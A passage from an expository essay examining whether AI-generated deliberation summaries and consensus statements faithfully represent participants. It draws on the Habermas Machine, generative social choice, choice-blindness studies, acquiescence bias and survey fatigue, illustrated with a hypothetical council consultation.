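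Tessler and colleagues accept part of this. They write that people may endorse a statement that does not entirely match their view because they see it as the outcome of a fair process. That is a success for their purpose, which was to find common ground, but it becomes a problem when an organiser reports the same ratings as proof that participants felt represented.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews several critics of the system and finds a recurring complaint that endorsement is not enough, and that participants must also be able to trace how their contributions are represented, contest that representation, and reshape it. One of the critics, Volpe, argues that optimising for consensus misreads Habermas, who did not think that deliberation should aim at consensus. The demand for tracing is practical and does not depend on what Habermas thought. If Ruth's comment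 went into such a system, she could object to the finished statement, but she could not tell whether her remark about the number 9 had shaped any of it.

### How much weight the minority gets

About 77% of the discussions in the main experiments began with some disagreement, often with three members on one side and two on the other. Tessler and colleagues analysed the texts to find out whether the machine's statements simply reflected the view of the larger side.

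They used a program that converts a passage into a list of 768 numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each question they converted a plain "yes, I agree" and a plain "no, I disagree", and drew a line between the two. Every opinion and every group statement then had a position somewhere along that line. In simplified form, they looked for the weight *w* that best fits

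position of the statement = *w* × position of the minority + (1 − *w*) × position of the majority.

If *w* were 0, the machine would be ignoring the minority. The minority made up 29% of the group on average, and *w* was 0.29 for the first statements, in proportion to the minority's size. It rose to 0.36 after the critiques. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first statement appeals to the majority, which prompts the minority to object, and the revision moves towards the minority's view. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes the same result as a tendency to over-weight minority viewpoints. The choice between these descriptions depends on whether a statement should reflect the numbers in the group or answer the strongest objections.

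The finding is reassuring in one respect, because a system that maximises approval could easily have learned to please three people out of five. But the 0.36 was calculated from texts, not from minority members' reports of whether they felt represented. Softening a statement's tone can move it along the line even if it still leaves out the minority's reason. A statement can also express a position that nobody holds. If three residents want Mill Lane closed every morning and two want it open every morning, a statement in favour of closing it on some mornings falls between them, but perhaps none of the five would choose it. The positions are also approximate. An opinion's position on the line had a correlation of 0.64 with how strongly its writer reported agreeing, which is good for such a method but leaves much of the variation unexplained.

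People's own positions, meanwhile, moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. Among discussions that began with disagreement, support for the majority position grew in 29% to 32%, and support for the minority position grew in 20% to 26%. The text gave the minority somewhat more than its share, even as some people in the minority were changing sides.

### When an average hides a minority

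Suppose 900 Mill Lane residents say whether they approve of the group statement, and 810 do. The council reports 90% approval. Ninety of the 900 depend on the number 9 bus, and the result could be the same whether all of them approved or none did.

| | Bus users who approve | Other residents who approve | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objections spread evenly | 81 of 90 | 729 of 810 | 90% |
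| Every bus user objects | 0 of 90 | 810 of 810 | 90% |

In the first case, the statement has scattered critics, as any text would. In the second, every objection comes from the one group that the closure could seriously harm, and the statement has failed completely for that group. Overall approval is the same in both cases, so the council can't distinguish them by setting an approval threshold for adoption.

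An average rating hides the same thing. If the 810 each give the statement 6 out of 7 and the 90 each give it 1, the mean is 5.5. The mean is also 5.5 if half the town gives a bland statement 5 and the other half gives it 6. The council would have to look at the spread of the ratings, and then at who gave the low ones. This is easy here because the council has the original comments and can count approval separately among the people who mentioned the bus. It should choose such groups before it looks at the answers, since anyone can find some group in 900 responses that disliked the text.

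A small sample can easily miss a minority of this size. If the council drew five residents at random, the chance that none of them depended on the bus would be 0.9⁵, or 59%. Most of the remaining groups would have exactly one bus user, who would be a fifth of the group although bus users are a tenth of the town. The finding that the Habermas Machine gives minorities at least their proportional weight concerns minorities of one or two people in groups of five. Tessler and colleagues think the method could in theory scale to hundreds of people, but they did not test larger groups, so it is not known whether 90 objectors among 900 would keep their weight.

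### Several statements instead of one

A council could publish a short list of statements, each representing part of the town, so that no single text has to represent everyone. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for writing such a list, called a slate. The goal is for every person to find one statement on the slate that captures their viewpoint well, and for each statement to represent an equal share of the people.

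Under this definition, a slate of statements is fair if no sufficiently large group has a certain kind of complaint. Suppose 100 people are assigned to five statements, with 20 people per statement. The slate is unfair if there is another possible statement that at least 20 people would all rate at a certain level or higher, say "very well", while they all rate their assigned statements below that level. A group of that size is large enough to deserve a statement of its own. In general, with *n* people and *k* statements, a group needs at least *n*/*k* members to have this complaint.

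To build the slate, the method looks for the statement that would best satisfy a group of 20 people, judged by the group's least satisfied member. It adds that statement, sets aside the 20 people who like it most, and repeats the search among the remaining 80, and so on until it has five statements. Fish and colleagues prove that this always yields a fair slate if the model writes the best possible statement each time and perfectly predicts people's ratings. In practice they used GPT-4o, whose predictions differed from people's actual ratings by an average of 0.93 on a seven-level scale.

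In an August 2024 trial, 100 US residents wrote about abortion. GPT-4o condensed each person's answers into a few lists and a short overview, and the method used these to build a slate of five statements. Three were clearly pro-choice, one was pro-life, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but support for legal access in cases of special hardship.

The people who had written the answers never saw the slate. Fish and colleagues recruited another 100 US residents and asked them, for each statement, "how well does this summary capture your viewpoint on abortion?" This wording is much closer to representation than the Habermas Machine's question about agreement. The scale runs from "very poorly" (0) to "exceptionally" (6), and most of its levels are favourable so that people can distinguish a good fit from a very good one. But like the support groups in the dementia study, the new participants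 could not show whether GPT-4o had interpreted the original 100 people's answers correctly. For example, it might have dropped a condition when it condensed someone's answers.

The new participants also rated a comparison slate, which GPT-4o had written in a single step from all the original answers. For each slate, Fish and colleagues then assigned 20 people to each statement so that the average rating was as high as possible.

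| Rating of the assigned statement | Slate from the method | Comparison slate |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptionally | 54 | 50 |
| Excellently | 30 | 28 |
| Well or very well | 15 | 19 |
| Less than well | 1 | 3 |
| Mean, from 0 to 6 | 5.31 | 5.15 |

The researchers chose which of each person's ratings to count after seeing them all, so the first column doesn't establish that 84 people in 100 felt excellently represented, even though they did give those ratings. The mean of all ratings across the ten statements was only 2.74, between "moderately" and "well". Some of the rise from 2.74 to 5.31 is legitimate, since a pro-life participant has no reason to like a pro-choice statement and the slate is supposed to offer her another. But choosing ratings this way would produce some of the rise whatever the statements contained.

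To see how much the matching could raise the mean, suppose all 100 people had chosen their ratings at random. Their ratings would average 3, but the highest of five random ratings averages about 5.3, and a matching that gave nearly everyone their favourite would average only slightly less. Random answers could therefore produce almost the same mean as the trial's 5.31. The real participants were surely not answering at random, because in the first survey GPT-4o could predict people's ratings reasonably well from what they had written. Still, 5.31 means little unless it is compared with the result for something else that went through the same matching.

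The comparison slate did go through it, and scored within 0.16 of the other. Both slates scored near the top of the scale, which leaves little room for a better statement to score higher. Any five sensible statements covering the familiar positions on abortion would probably do well with Americans who can pick their favourite. The small difference may be real, but it is weak evidence that the careful method represented people much better than a single request to GPT-4o.

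Fish and colleagues also compared the slates without using averages. For each slate, they took the other slate's statements as alternatives and looked for the largest group that would be entitled to complain if it had 20 members. That group had five people for their own slate and nine for the comparison slate. This separates the slates rather more clearly than the means do, and it also shows who lost out. All five people said that a statement calling for abortion to be criminalised in every case captured their view "exceptionally", and none of them had been assigned a statement they rated so highly. Under the definition of fairness, they are not entitled to complain because there are fewer than 20 of them. The bus users of Mill Lane would be in the same position on a slate of five, since they make up only a tenth of the town.

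For high-stakes decisions, Fish and colleagues propose letting participants vote on one another's statements alongside the slate, and adopting the slate only if no sufficiently large group has been ignored. This would bring the original contributors back into the check, but it would still protect only groups above the minimum size.

### A slate with a word limit

The follow-up paper, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), replaces the fixed number of statements with a limit on total length. Each person in effect controls an equal share of the words. In the paper's example, nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite. Giving both opinions statements of the same length could mislead a reader, so the paper's definition of fairness gives nine tenths of the space to the nine. The tenth person can also have her own statement if it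 fits in a tenth of the words, whereas a slate of five statements could ignore a minority of 10%.

Boehmer and colleagues also dropped the assumption that the model predicts perfectly. They prove that the guarantee weakens gradually as the predictions get worse, and that no method could do much better with predictions of the same quality. In tests on online drug reviews and on residents' suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky, their system scored higher than four alternatives. One alternative used five statements of unlimited length. Its slates were two to three times as long, but it scored lower, partly because none of the five statements came close to some people's views.

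This is weaker evidence about participants than the abortion trial, though. The people who wrote the reviews and suggestions didn't rate the slates, because the researchers considered that infeasible. Instead, the researchers had GPT-4o estimate how well each statement would suit each person, using different instructions from the ones their system used to build the slate. The two sets of estimates agreed only weakly. That makes the test more independent, but it also means that GPT-4o often gave different answers when asked in two ways what the same person would think.

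### Comparing summaries with the opinions of new readers

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) presents DeliberationBank, a far larger collection of human ratings. The researchers asked ten questions on subjects such as tipping, tariffs and refugees, and 300 Americans answered each one, for a total of 3,000 opinions. Five language models wrote 750 summaries of various subsets of these opinions. Another 4,500 people then rated the summaries, six people to each.

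These raters judged the summaries against their own opinions. Each wrote down their opinion on the question, then scored one summary from 1 to 5 on four dimensions. Representativeness is how far the summary reflects the rater's own perspective, informativeness is how much useful information it provides, neutrality is whether it gives a balanced view, and policy approval is whether the rater would approve of policymakers using it to make decisions. Separating representativeness from policy approval improves on asking a single question, because it lets a rater say that a summary is fit to use even though it doesn't reflect her view.

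But the raters' opinions were not among those the models had summarised. A low score for representativeness could mean that the model left out a view it had been given, or that nobody in the subset had expressed that view. The data are therefore good evidence about how readers receive such summaries, but weaker evidence about how faithfully the summaries reflect the opinions the models were given. Small minorities could also be missed, as in the groups of five, because more than half of random sets of six raters would include nobody from a minority of 10%.

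The researchers tested whether models could predict how represented each person would feel. They gave several models the same material as the human raters, including the opinion each rater had written, and asked for the same scores. The correlation with the human scores never rose above 0.4, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. For representativeness, the larger models reached about 0.30 to 0.35. Part of the gap may come from inconsistency among people, which can't be measured here because only one person gave each rating. Still, a council that replaced residents' answers with a model's guesses would get scores that match those answers only loosely.

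The researchers then trained a small model, DeliberationJudge, on the human ratings. It did better, with a correlation of 0.47 for representativeness on the original ten questions. On two new questions, about phones in schools and flexible working, the correlation fell to 0.20.

They used this judge to study how well summaries represent people with minority views. They collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, the one on tariffs and one on how AI had changed people's lives, and asked every participant whether they thought their view differed from most people's in the US. Language models summarised the opinions, and the judge scored how well each summary represented each person, from 0 to 1. People who thought they held a minority view got lower scores with every model. The gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. For comparison, the overall scores of the best and worst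 of the 18 models in the main benchmark differed by 0.07.

A second method, which picked out unusual opinions by the meaning of the texts, gave gaps of 0.03 and 0.04. When the researchers split people at random into groups of the same sizes, the gap nearly vanished, so group size does not explain it. The people picked by the two methods overlapped by less than 10%. Many who felt alone in their view had written something fairly common, such as that they were unsure about tariffs and wanted more data. Many with unusual answers, including someone who uses AI to help ferment kombucha, did not think of themselves as a minority. A summary of 1,000 answers can reasonably leave out an answer like that, so a lower score does not always mean the summary is flawed.

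The people concerned also might not have given lower scores themselves. The gaps come from DeliberationJudge, which was trained on ratings where unusual opinions were presumably rare, so it may underrate how well a summary covers them. The random split cannot rule this out, because the same judge scored both halves. Asking the 1,000 people who wrote about tariffs to rate the summaries would have tested the claim directly, because their opinions had gone into the summaries and each person had said whether they felt in the minority.

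## Why people fail to notice that a text misstates them

Asking people to rate a summary of their own opinions only helps if they can tell when it misstates them. Before Ruth can object to the summary of her comment, she has to recall what she thinks about the closure, or work it out again. She also has to read the summary closely enough to understand it, and then notice that it leaves out one of her conditions. If she fails at any of these steps, she will probably press yes, just as she would for an accurate summary.

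How hard it is to notice that a summary misstates your view depends partly on what an attitude is, and psychologists disagree about that. Some think people store their attitudes. In Russell Fazio's version, memory links an object, such as a road closure, to an evaluation of it, and the stronger the link, the more easily the evaluation comes to mind. If that is right, a false summary should clash with the view the reader already holds. Those who miss mistakes should mostly be people with weak views, and anyone who misses one should later return to their own view.

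Others think people construct an attitude when asked for it, using whatever is at hand. Daryl Bem argued that when people have only weak inner cues, they infer their own attitudes as an outsider would, from what they have said and done. On this account, Ruth would treat the summary as evidence of what she thinks, and would have little else to compare it with. Even people who care a great deal could miss mistakes, and accepting a mistake could change what they say next time.

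### Swapping an answer after someone gives it

Choice blindness is the failure to notice that a choice or answer presented as one's own is not the one originally given. Petter Johansson and colleagues at Lund University in Sweden first demonstrated it in 2005. *The malleability of political attitudes* (Strandberg, 2020) describes the procedure. Participants looked at photographs of two women and pointed to the face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them a photograph and asked them to explain their choice. On some trials, the experimenter used a hidden second card to give them the photograph they had rejected. Most of the time they accepted it and gave reasons for preferring it.

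Two other psychologists, James Moore and Patrick Haggard, objected that nobody cares much which of two strangers is more attractive. They suggested that testing people's moral views would be more convincing.

In 2012, Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg tested whether people would notice that their survey answers had been reversed. They gave 160 volunteers a two-page survey on a clipboard and asked them to rate how far they agreed with 12 moral statements. Some of the statements were printed on a slip of paper lightly glued over the first page. When participants folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to stronger glue on the back and came off, exposing reversed versions of two statements. The ratings did not change, so someone who had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale now appeared to agree that they should be permitted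 to.

Participants then read three statements aloud, including the two altered ones. The experimenter restated each answer ("so you do agree that...") and asked for their reasons. *People Can Be Tricked into Reversing Their Opinions on Morality* (Corbyn, 2012) reports that 69% accepted at least one altered statement, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view on at least one. The rate for a single statement would be lower, since each person read two altered statements. Skimming can hardly explain the whole result, because participants read the words aloud and heard the experimenter repeat what they meant.

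People's explanations of altered answers also sounded genuine. Independent raters read the explanations and estimated what rating each person must have given. Strandberg reports that the raters found no discernible difference between explanations of altered and unaltered answers. So if the council asked Ruth why the summary represents her, a fluent answer would not show that it does.

### A false summary of someone's politics

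Of these experiments, a study of Swedish voters in the last weeks of the 2010 election campaign comes closest to testing a false AI summary. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, recruited people in Malmö and Lund. Participants marked how they intended to vote on a line running from the left-wing coalition to the right-wing one. They then rated 12 statements on which the coalitions disagreed, such as "Gasoline taxes should be increased".

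While participants wrote, the experimenter secretly filled in a second set of ratings that supported the other side, and stuck it over theirs when they handed back the form. Participants explained several of these ratings and could change any that looked wrong. The experimenter then laid a transparent sheet, coloured red for the left and blue for the right, over the form and counted with the participant how many answers fell on each side. Participants explained the total and marked their voting intention again.

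The experimenters altered an average of 6.8 answers for each of 113 people. Each participant had to explain about four of the altered answers, on average, and corrected about one, or 22% of them. Nearly half corrected none. Those who made corrections said they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale, and only one person suspected tampering.

The total resembles an AI summary because it condenses many answers into one claim about the whole person. Participants could mistake an altered rating for petrol tax for their own marking error, but the total placed people who meant to vote for the left on the right, or vice versa. The total contradicted the original position of 92% of participants, and all of them accepted it as their own.

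However, this does not mean that 92% of people would approve a false summary of an accurate record. In the experiment, the mistake was in the ratings. The total counted those ratings correctly, and participants had helped to count them, which is why Hall and colleagues call the result obvious as well as remarkable. Ruth's comment is intact, and the model introduced the mistake when it summarised her. The experiment is a better guide to what happens when one summary builds on another. Suppose the council asked Ruth to approve summaries of her answers to twelve questions, and then a profile compiled from those summaries. If she missed a few mistakes in the summaries, the profile would look sound when she checked it against them.

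Many people also changed how they meant to vote. On the 100 mm line, they moved an average of 16 mm towards the false total, compared with less than 2 mm for the 47 people whose answers the experimenters had left alone. One in ten switched coalitions, and another 19% went from supporting a coalition to being undecided. (The study's abstract says 48% were willing to consider changing coalition, but that figure includes the 12% who were undecided throughout.) About half of those whose voting intention was not influenced by the false total said they were ignoring it because of their ideology or how they had voted before. So some people can accept a summary as a correct account of their answers without treating it as a good description of their politics. The council would miss this if it asked only whether they accepted the summary.

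Strandberg reports a similar study from the 2016 US election. In New York, 136 people rated Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on 12 leadership traits, and the experimenters moved most of their strongest preferences towards the middle. When asked why their answers were so open-minded, 94% gave reasons. One Trump supporter said, "I guess I fall somewhere in the middle". In an online version with 498 people, 72% gave reasons. But the false feedback did not change people's overall ratings of the candidates' competence or how much they favoured them, so the further effect seen in Swedish voters did not appear here.

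### When an accepted mistake changes the view

In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tested whether people go back to their own view after accepting a false one. In two experiments, with 140 and 232 people, participants rated 12 policy statements on a tablet. It then showed them four of their answers, two of which it had moved to the opposite side of the scale. Half the participants only read out each statement and said how far they agreed with it, while the other half also explained why. Both groups could change an answer by pressing a button, which makes this fairly close to a summary with an edit button. Participants corrected 48% of the false answers in the first experiment and 50% in the second.

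Participants rated the same statements again a few minutes later, and once more after about a week. Answers the tablet had not altered hardly changed, as one would expect if people store their attitudes. But when people had accepted a false answer, their ratings a few minutes later had moved towards it by about 17 mm on a 100 mm scale across both experiments, and giving reasons added roughly another 10 mm. A week later, shifts of about 10 mm and 20 mm remained. In the second experiment, 47% of the accepted false answers were still on the opposite side of the scale from the original after a week, compared with 17% of the unaltered ones.

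People who accept a false answer may hold weaker views, which might have drifted anyway. Comparing all the altered answers with all the unaltered ones, whether or not people caught the changes, rules out this explanation because the tablet chose at random which answers to alter. After a few minutes, the altered answers had moved about 12 or 13 mm further than the unaltered ones in the two experiments. After a week, the gap was about 5 mm in the first and 7 mm in the second. People had corrected half the altered answers, which made these differences smaller.

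Giving reasons had mixed effects. People who had to explain their answers corrected somewhat more of the false ones (53% against 44% in the first experiment, and 56% against 46% in the second), though the difference was not statistically clear. But when they failed to catch a false answer, they moved further towards it, and how long they talked made no difference. Even among people who did correct an answer, those who spent longer on it moved slightly towards the false position. The researchers had noticed that people often began to argue for the answer on the screen before rejecting it. So asking Ruth to explain her approval might help her notice the missing bus, but if she didn't notice it, explaining could make her more attached to the summary.

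Strandberg and colleagues think both accounts of attitudes are partly right. They suggest that people who accept a false answer have two memories to reconcile, their original answer and the one they saw on the screen. If someone first answered 70 and then saw 25, giving both memories equal weight would produce a new answer of about 48. On average, the shifts in people's answers after a few minutes were consistent with equal weighting, although the researchers did not design the experiments to test this.

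If AI summaries have a similar effect, asking people twice would not solve the problem. Ruth might approve a summary today that says she simply "supports" the closure, and as a result care less about the number 9 next week. The council would take her second yes as confirmation of the first, even though the first had helped to produce it. It would have to go back to her comment to find out what she originally thought.

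The evidence for a lasting effect is still limited. It comes from one group of researchers, whose participants were in their early twenties on average. According to Strandberg and colleagues, swaps in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) changed preferences for faces at first, but the effect was gone a week later.

### Noticing without saying so

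Most of these experiments count a change as missed if the person doesn't object. But people may notice a change and keep quiet, out of politeness or because objecting is too much trouble.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found hints that annotators, the people whose judgements developers use to train AI models, can fail to notice when a text misstates their choices. Fifty people recruited through Prolific each chose the better AI response in 20 pairs. For four of the pairs, the next page showed only the response they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked for their reasons. People explicitly objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 never objected.

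The annotators were judging unfamiliar text, and many of the choices were probably close. They agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, where chance would give about 50%. Losing track of which of two similar responses one preferred is a smaller failure than accepting a reversal of one's politics, so the 9% is weak evidence of how well Ruth would check a summary of her own views.

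In 34.5% of the swaps, people's explanations described the response they had really chosen, not the one swapped in. In 21% they described the swapped-in response, and in 35.5% they were too vague to tell, such as "Good response. I like it". Language models did most of this sorting, with a manual check. Wu sees the 34.5% as a sign of implicit memory, but people who had barely looked at the page would write the same thing. Nine participants never objected during the task but described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards.

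*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct challenge to choice blindness. Across two experiments, 64 people chose between pairs of images, and in 8 of 30 trials the computer then showed them the rejected image as their choice. Participants' pupils widened after these swaps, a sign of surprise, whether or not they said anything. After the researchers explained the trick, participants also picked out swaps they had not reported at the time. Grassi and colleagues conclude that people detect the mismatch but hesitate to report it, and that results depend heavily on the design, including how different the two images are.

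This is good evidence that people sometimes notice a swap without reporting it. It is weaker evidence that people in the political studies knew what had happened. People's pupils can widen before they can say what is wrong, and people may find it easier to pick out swaps once they know there were some. In the first experiment, only 11 people had data for swaps that they neither reported nor identified later, which is too few to tell whether their pupils behaved differently. The participants were also judging whether a picture was the one they had chosen, which has a yes-or-no answer, whereas a summary can be partly right.

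Two findings from the political studies suggest that many people did miss the changes. In the Swedish election study, many participants were openly surprised when they learned what they had accepted. The tablet users' views moved towards answers they had not given and stayed there for a week, which would be odd if they had known the answers were not theirs. This shift is not decisive evidence, because people can also persuade themselves by arguing for a position they know is not their own, as Janis and King found in 1954.

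Wu argues that for training AI, it doesn't matter whether people miss a mistake or notice it and keep quiet, because the developer records the same wrong choice either way. The same is true of the council's list of approvals. But the difference matters for improving the check. If residents notice mistakes and keep quiet, the council should make it easier to object. If they don't notice, they need help comparing the summary with their views.

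### How far the results apply to AI summaries

The share of changes people catch varies a great deal between experiments, so there is no single rate to apply to summaries.

| What people had judged or chosen | Changes they caught | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| The better of two AI responses | 9% | Wu |
| Clinton and Trump's leadership traits, on paper | 12% | Strandberg |
| The more attractive of two faces | 13% | Grassi and colleagues |
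| Swedish election issues, on paper | 22% | Hall and colleagues |
| Clinton and Trump's leadership traits, online | 41% | Strandberg |
| Swedish policy statements, on a tablet | 48% and 50% | Strandberg and colleagues |
| Divisive Swedish issues, on a tablet | 58% | Strandberg |
| Chocolate with brand names (children) | 80% | Strandberg |

Trust may explain some of this. People don't expect the writing on a sheet of paper to change, and doubting the form would have meant doubting the researcher holding it. People are used to websites going wrong, which may be one reason the online participants caught more changes than those in New York. But the online version also gave more detailed instructions to pay attention to the ratings, and it took place closer to the election, so the cause is unclear. Ruth is in a better position than these participants because she knows that the text is a machine's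 summary and not her own answer. She may still blame herself for a mistake in it. In the study of divisive issues, a third of those who corrected an answer thought they had misread something, a third blamed something external such as a glitch, and a third said they had changed their minds.

People also tend to notice changes more often when they hold a view strongly, as the stored account predicts. In the second tablet experiment, people had been more confident in the answers they later corrected (an average of 77 out of 100) than in those they let through (58). Ruth feels strongly about her mother's bus, which should help her notice a misstatement, but strong views don't guarantee that she will. In the study of divisive issues, the software could turn an answer of 99% into 1%, and people still missed 42% of the changes. The council couldn't find reliable checkers by asking who follows politics,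 either. Hall and colleagues found no link between corrections and how engaged or certain people said they were in general, and Strandberg notes that some politicians and political commentators missed changes.

The experimenters also introduced a different kind of mistake from the one in Ruth's summary. They replaced one answer with another, usually its opposite, so people saw a false statement. Ruth's summary contains little that she would deny, and its main fault is that it leaves out the bus. To notice this, she has to think of the bus with no false statement to prompt her. That is probably harder than spotting a reversal, but none of these experiments tested it. People do sometimes notice an omission, as the religious participant in the values-card interview did when she insisted that her card should apply only to Christians.

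The biggest difference may be whether people can still see their own words. These experiments hid or replaced the original answer, so people had to rely on memory. If the council shows Ruth's comment beside the summary, she can compare the two without having to recall what she wrote. This ought to help, but none of the experiments compared people who could see their original answer with people who could not. Wu acknowledges that professional annotation platforms often keep both responses on the screen, and that people there may miss a different share of swaps than participants in the experiment did.

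In the nearest comparison, Wu told fifteen language models that they had chosen a response they had in fact rejected. Most models rejected the false claim nearly every time when their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. When the conversation contained only their choice, four models accepted the claim significantly more often, including DeepSeek-R1, whose acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still rejected it almost every time, and one rejected it more often without its reasoning. Having a record to check clearly helps some models, but a model processes everything in its conversation, while Ruth may not look back at her comment. The Brazilian interviewee who submitted a chatbot's generic offer of help as a summary could probably have scrolled up and seen the whole interview.

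## Agreeing out of habit and answering when tired

Ruth may also press yes without comparing the summary with her views. Some people do this out of acquiescence, the habit of agreeing regardless of the question. Others would answer carefully if they weren't tired, but by the time they see the summary they just want to finish.

### How researchers measure acquiescence

Researchers can't tell from a single yes whether someone read carefully or agreed out of habit, but they can estimate the habit across a group. They write a statement and its reverse and give each to a random half of the people. If people answered only on content, the share agreeing with the statement would match the share disagreeing with its reverse. Researchers take any excess agreement as a sign of the habit, which they call acquiescence.

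Suppose the council tries this with 400 residents, each of whom has received a summary of their own comment. It shows 200 of them the sentence "This summary represents what I said", and 168 agree, or 84%. The other 200 see "This summary does not represent what I said", and 144 disagree, or 72%. The council assigned the sentences at random, so the summaries should be about equally good in both groups, but approval is 12 points higher in the group where residents expressed it by agreeing.

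Hill and Roberts (2023), in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, give a way to correct such results. In simplified form:

agreement with the statement = *b* + *a*

disagreement with its reverse = *b* − *a*

Here *b* is the share of people who would approve if there were no acquiescence, and *a* is the bias. Averaging the two results gives *b* = 78%, and halving the gap between them gives *a* = 6 points. This assumes that the habit is equally strong with both wordings, which Hill and Roberts did not test. The correction applies only to the total, so the council would learn that about 12 of the 168 people who agreed probably did so out of habit, but not which 12.

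The psychologist Jon Krosnick, who has reviewed this research several times, puts the average effect at about ten percentage points. That is the whole gap, so it would count as 5 points in the formula. Hill and Roberts found much larger gaps on some questions. In six surveys in the United States and China, they asked 53 questions about rumours, conspiracy theories and political facts in both forms. On 52 of them, more people appeared to believe the claim when the question used the original wording. One statement was that the FBI director had alerted Congress to new Hillary Clinton emails shortly before the 2016 election. 64% appeared to believe this when they had to agree with the statement, but only 22% did when they had to disagree with its denial. On other questions the gap was close to zero.

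These results probably overstate the problem for a summary of Ruth's own comment, because she knows what she thinks about the number 9 bus. One explanation of acquiescence is that people agree by default when they don't know the answer. The gaps were generally larger in China, perhaps because many questions were about American affairs that people there had never come across. Ruth doesn't know what her 900 neighbours wrote. If the council asks her whether a group statement is fair to the whole town, she is in much the same position as someone in China who was asked about a rumour concerning Barack Obama's birth certificate, where the gap was 43 points.

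Hill and Roberts found more acquiescence among people who were younger, less educated, worse with numbers, or either very conservative or very liberal. People also acquiesced more when a statement suited their politics. They believed widely reported fake news stories more when the stories favoured their own side, by 15 points with the original wording and 8 points with the reversed wording. A summary of a person's own comment nearly always favours that person's view, so people may acquiesce to it in the same way, even if it leaves out a condition they had set.

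Such differences between groups can also mislead an organiser looking for people the text has left out. Political scientists in the 1950s thought that less educated Americans were more authoritarian, until *The American Voter* (1960) showed that they were simply agreeing with more of the statements they were given. If the council compares approval across the town, the residents who agree most readily will look the best represented, even if their summaries are the worst.

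Researchers have disagreed about whether acquiescence affects yes-or-no questions like Ruth's as well as agree-or-disagree statements. Smith (2009) contrasts Krosnick's argument that it should affect both with earlier findings by Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser that suggest otherwise. Hill and Roberts found the bias with several answer formats, including one that offered "Yes, true" and "No, false", which supports Krosnick's argument. However, their participants were judging claims about the world, which they might have needed to look up, whereas Ruth can check what a summary says about her own bus from what she already knows.

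### Why people settle for an easy answer

In 1991 Krosnick brought the idea of satisficing into survey research. People satisfice when they settle for an answer that is good enough to move on. He expected them to do this more when the task is difficult and when they have little ability or motivation to do it. Suppose Mill Lane is the last of twelve proposals in the council's online consultation, and Ruth sees summaries of her twelve comments at the end, an hour after she began.

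Ruth can read a summary in a few seconds, but checking it against the original comment takes much longer, and she has to do that twelve times.

A participant's ability to check a summary against her comment depends on her circumstances as well as her reading skill. On a phone, she may be unable to see the two together. Someone who reads English as a second language has to work harder at each sentence, and both of them will find it hard to concentrate after an hour of writing.

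She is probably less motivated by now too, because she came to make a point about the bus and has made it. Unless the council explains that its officers will read the summary instead of her comment, she has little reason to think the last screen matters.

A tired person will look for the answer that takes the least effort, which may be yes or no depending on the form. *Exhaustive or Exhausting* reports an experiment that randomly varied the order of questions in household interviews in Liberia and Malawi, which lasted two to three hours. An extra hour of interviewing made people 10% to 64% more likely to skip a question. *Survey ordering and the measurement of welfare* explains that they skipped by answering "No", because that spared them the follow-up questions. Reported spending on food fell by 25% for each extra hour.

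Tired people may also say that they don't know. *I Am So Tired! I Don't Know What to Do!*, a Bank of Canada study, found more "Don't know" answers when questions about interest, inflation and risk came at the end of a survey. The study reports that this lowered measured financial literacy by 5% to 15%.

In Ruth's check, yes is likely to be the easiest answer because it finishes the task. If she presses no, the council will presumably ask her what is wrong, and she will have to write again. The form may not offer "I haven't really checked", though that would be the honest answer for many people.

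### How much length and position matter

People are less willing to start a survey if they expect it to be long. Galesic and Bosnjak (2009), in *Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality*, invited people to a web survey, and 75% started it when told it would take 10 minutes, 65% when told 20, and 62% when told 30. They also put blocks of questions in random order, and found that people answered a question faster, wrote less, and gave more uniform ratings when it came late. Neuert (2024), in *The Effect of Question Positioning on Data Quality in Web Surveys*, ran two experiments, one with eye tracking, and also found lower-quality answers at the end of a questionnaire than at the beginning.

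Shorter answers are a particular worry for a check that relies on people to add what is missing. In Ghana, researchers randomly varied the order in which one person described the working lives of everyone in the household. *Are we done yet* reports that moving someone one place back reduced the number of activities reported for them by 2.2%, and that on average about one activity in twelve went unreported. This could happen without anyone saying anything false, because people stopped mentioning things, as a tired resident might stop mentioning buses.

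More recent work suggests that the effect is often small. For *Surely Shorter is Better*, Hanson, Aizpurua and colleagues (2025) sent a questionnaire to 4,000 Austrian households. Half received a version expected to take 35 minutes, and half received one expected to take 50.

| | 35-minute version | 50-minute version |
|---|---|---|
| Response rate | 38% | 34% |
| Online participants who dropped out | 13% | 12% |
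| Average number of questions skipped, out of 121 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Variation in each person's ratings of 21 items near the end | 0.42 | 0.43 |

Only the difference in response rate was statistically significant. If the longer version had tired people, they should have skipped more questions and given more uniform ratings, and they did neither. But both versions were long. Revilla and Hoehne (2020) asked members of two German online panels about the maximum length of a survey, and the answers suggested a limit of 20 to 28 minutes. Perhaps most of the loss in quality had occurred by the end of the shorter version. The Austrian participants also received five euros in advance and a voucher for 10 or 25 euros afterwards, which may have kept them motivated.

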